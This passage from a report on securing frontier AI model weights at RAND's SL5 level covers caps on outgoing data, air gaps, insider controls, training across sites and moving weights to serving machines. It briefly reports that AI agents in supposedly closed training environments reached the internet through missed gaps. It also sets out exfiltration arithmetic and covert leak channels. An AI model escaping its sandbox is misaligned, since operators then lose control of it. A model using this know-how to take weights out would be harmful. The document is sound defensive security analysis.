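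That copy may be very small. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the weights' stored size, and preferably to assume less. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) explains why ordinary compression is a poor guide to how small the copy can be. Engineers who compress a model for serving need to unpack it quickly, so they accept a larger file. A thief unpacks it only once and can take as long as he likes. He can also repair much of the damage from compression with further training, at far less cost than training a model from scratch.

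At 100 KB per second, a thief couldn't copy the full terabyte during a 90-day training run. A copy a tenth of that size would take him less than two weeks. The stricter limit would delay him for two years, by which time rivals may have caught up with the model.

For the completely isolated network at SL5, RAND sets a different limit of 50 GB a month over all communication, including disks that people carry out. This limit would be weak on its own, because removing a full terabyte would take 20 months but removing a copy a tenth of the size would take only two. RAND relies more on having several people approve each removal, which should be rare. The device that carries the data may hold no more than a hundredth of the weights, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model.

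A cap on volume doesn't protect encryption keys. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so at 100 KB per second it can leave in about a third of a millisecond. A thief who steals an encrypted disk in transit needs only the key to read it.

### The condition behind the limit

Thiergart and colleagues write that a cap works only if the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the company needs some other control.

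Pretraining easily meets this condition. A hundred approved statistics per step would use about an eightieth of even the stricter limit. But the margin shrinks quickly as engineers ask for more detail, and one number per step from each of 32,000 GPUs would be four times that limit.

Running a model for the company's own staff can break the condition. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI research assistant each write 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token. Together they produce 2 MB per second, 20 times the looser limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning text inside the enclave and sending out only its conclusions. They also suggest having the protected model write a short plan for an experiment and letting less capable models outside the enclave carry it out. A company could also move the systems that use the output into the enclave, so the data never crosses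 the boundary.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and that companies could apply them with little effect on legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The experts may have had different work in mind. A pretraining run needs to send out very little data, while an interpretability researcher may want billions of activations. RAND also notes that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protection.

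### Why the public service can't move inside

RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts production use from full isolation, and the SL5 Network contains nothing the public can reach. A company can therefore train a model on the network and let its own staff use it, but can't sell access to the model from inside the network.

Even without the ban on outside connections, a large public service would exceed the limits on outgoing data. Nevo's estimate of ChatGPT's output in 2024 works out to about 145 KB per second, which is above even the looser limit, and current services probably produce far more. The company could split the traffic evenly among ten enclaves, but an attacker who got into all ten could still collect all the output.

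A sealed site suits a training run better than sealed chips do, because code can change, machines can fail and checkpoints can accumulate without any weights leaving the site.

Inference is still easier to put in a secure building, as long as the public doesn't need access. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo proposes that the US government build small pilot facilities that run inference but not pretraining, and a full-scale site later. The pilots would serve government users, help engineers test the technology, and provide an emergency location for a model whose importance became clear only after training. They are easier to build because inference needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

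### Training across several sites

A company may want to train one model in several places if no single site has enough power or chips. The SL5 Standard makes this very difficult because it bars direct network connections between the sites' Weight Enclaves and caps each one's outgoing data.

With ordinary training methods, the sites have to combine their gradients at every step. At 100 KB per second, sending one step's 2 TB of gradients would take about 230 days, while the step itself takes about 20 seconds.

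A courier who drives 12 TB of disks for six hours moves data at an average of more than 500 MB per second, over 5,000 times the limit on the capped connection in the example. But each delivery still takes hours. Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning with one exchange of gradients a day as a speculative possibility. If each step took 20 seconds, a site would run more than 4,000 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model would drift apart.

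Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better than pretraining, because some systems already generate attempts with slightly old weights. Nobody has published a test of daily exchanges by courier at this scale.

Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure the rule has to stay this strict. They ask whether long-distance lines between enclaves could be made safe against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, they expect relying on disks to severely limit training across sites or rule it out. They have asked for evidence on the security of such lines and for ideas about how to train across sites using disks.

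One site may be enough for some time. NVIDIA estimates that about 220 Rubin racks could train a ten-trillion-weight model in a month, and a large data centre could hold that many. A company that wants many times as many racks for a single run would have to build them all in one place or accept weaker protection.

### Tools that need the outside world

Reinforcement learning now often trains models to use tools, such as web browsers and programming environments, and many of these tools need an internet connection. In 2026, AI agents in supposedly closed training and test environments reached the internet more than once through gaps their operators had missed. The machines running those environments had some route to the outside. A network with no outside connection wouldn't have had those gaps, but a model trained on it couldn't use live websites.

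The company can bring much of the outside world onto the SL5 Network by storing screened copies of web pages, software packages and documentation, and by running imitation services that respond like real ones. But the copies may be out of date, and the model gets no practice with the unpredictable behaviour of live systems.

Programming environments bring two of the standard's rules into conflict. The model writes new code every time, so nobody can review it first, and it has to run on the confined machines outside the Weight Enclave. The model's commands then have to cross the capped boundary. If the 10,000 copies in the earlier example sent out only a tenth of their text as commands, the flow would be 200 KB per second, twice the looser limit. The company would have to raise the limit, slow the training or make an exception to the ban on unreviewed code in the enclave.

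### Insiders and malware

A seal around a building has people working inside it, so the standard restricts them too. It requires two people with the highest of five clearance levels to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone else, including an outside engineer repairing a machine, needs a continuous escort from someone with that clearance. The company screens staff before giving them access and again every 13 to 18 months, more often at the higher levels. RAND's SL5 adds armed guards and frequent (for example, weekly) inspections of every device for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics.

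A private company can't investigate its staff as a government can, however, and Thiergart and colleagues think it may need the government's help to reach the protection they aim for. Some laws also limit how closely employers can monitor their staff. The draft names California and Illinois as states where monitoring may be difficult, and gives San Francisco as an example of where a company might put a remote office on the network.

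The company would also certify its own site. Under the standard, its chief security officer or a site security manager would do this, whereas a government body would certify an intelligence agency's site. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

Attackers have also crossed air gaps, the physical breaks between isolated networks and the outside world. RAND cites press reports that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in through a recruited insider and infected suppliers. It also cites research in which isolated computers leaked data through their speakers or by using memory modules as radio transmitters. Such leaks are usually slow, so they could expose a key much more easily than a terabyte of weights.

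A company can test for leaks before an attacker finds one. At SL4, RAND recommends that software inside the protected area keep trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If that computer ever receives a message from the software, the isolation has failed. People should also try to get data out, starting from the machine that holds the weights.

### Cost and construction time

Nevo wrote in his IFP essay that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a capable state's most determined operations. He estimated that full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and thought nobody was likely to build one without US government support. In his plan, the government would own the sites and run them with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

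He gives two reasons why companies won't do this alone. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. In 2024, RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet even RAND's SL4 rules on isolated storage, so a company that trains on rented machines would need a special arrangement.

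The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but building the facilities and adding the security features to new chips both take years. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks companies on their present course are unlikely to reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research.

The Task Force recommends preparing the slow parts now and deciding later whether to adopt the full rules. A company that already had suitable buildings and chips could switch to them within about six months of deciding to, and its staff could work under lighter rules until then. Nevo also argues for having the option ready, and says that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to the head of security at an AI company, adds that preparing early reduces productivity less. If a company waits until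 security is critical, its engineers will have to use whatever the security team can put together quickly.

These arguments support starting construction before anyone is sure the site is necessary. But researchers working inside the finished site still lose remote access, outside tools and much of their freedom to run new code.

### Moving finished weights to the serving fleet

If the company wants to sell access to the model, a copy has to leave the site. Sending a terabyte through the capped connection would take too long, so the weights would travel on encrypted disks.

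The company can use the sealed-serving procedure to move the finished weights out of the site. Software inside the site encrypts the weights with a new key, and staff carry the encrypted file out to ordinary cloud storage. The key leaves the site separately, in a form that only the key management system can read. Every readable copy made before encryption stays inside the site, so a careless backup made during training can't undo this protection.

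Once the weights leave the training site, they are only as safe as the serving machines and the key system. A thief who could never get into the training site might rent a server in the right data centre, attack its memory connection and forge an attestation. So a model's protection could drop from close to SL5 before release to nearer SL4 the day after. RAND proposes loading the weights, inside the isolated network, into HSM-like devices that still need to be invented. Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted disks for large transfers between enclaves. A company can use these today, but their security depends on keeping a key secret.

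RAND's devices would be awkward to manage even if they existed. A large service runs thousands of copies of a model. If the devices could take in weights only inside the training site, the company would have to send every device back there for each new version. Letting the devices pass weights to one another, which RAND left as an open question, would avoid this.

A company could avoid the transfer by keeping its strongest model inside and selling access to a weaker one. That would suit a company that earns more from its model's research than from customers, a situation Thiergart and colleagues expect. A company that still depends on customers has to send a copy out of the site, but only once per release. A training run that saves as often as Ling-1T's makes 30 checkpoints a day, and none of those would have to leave.
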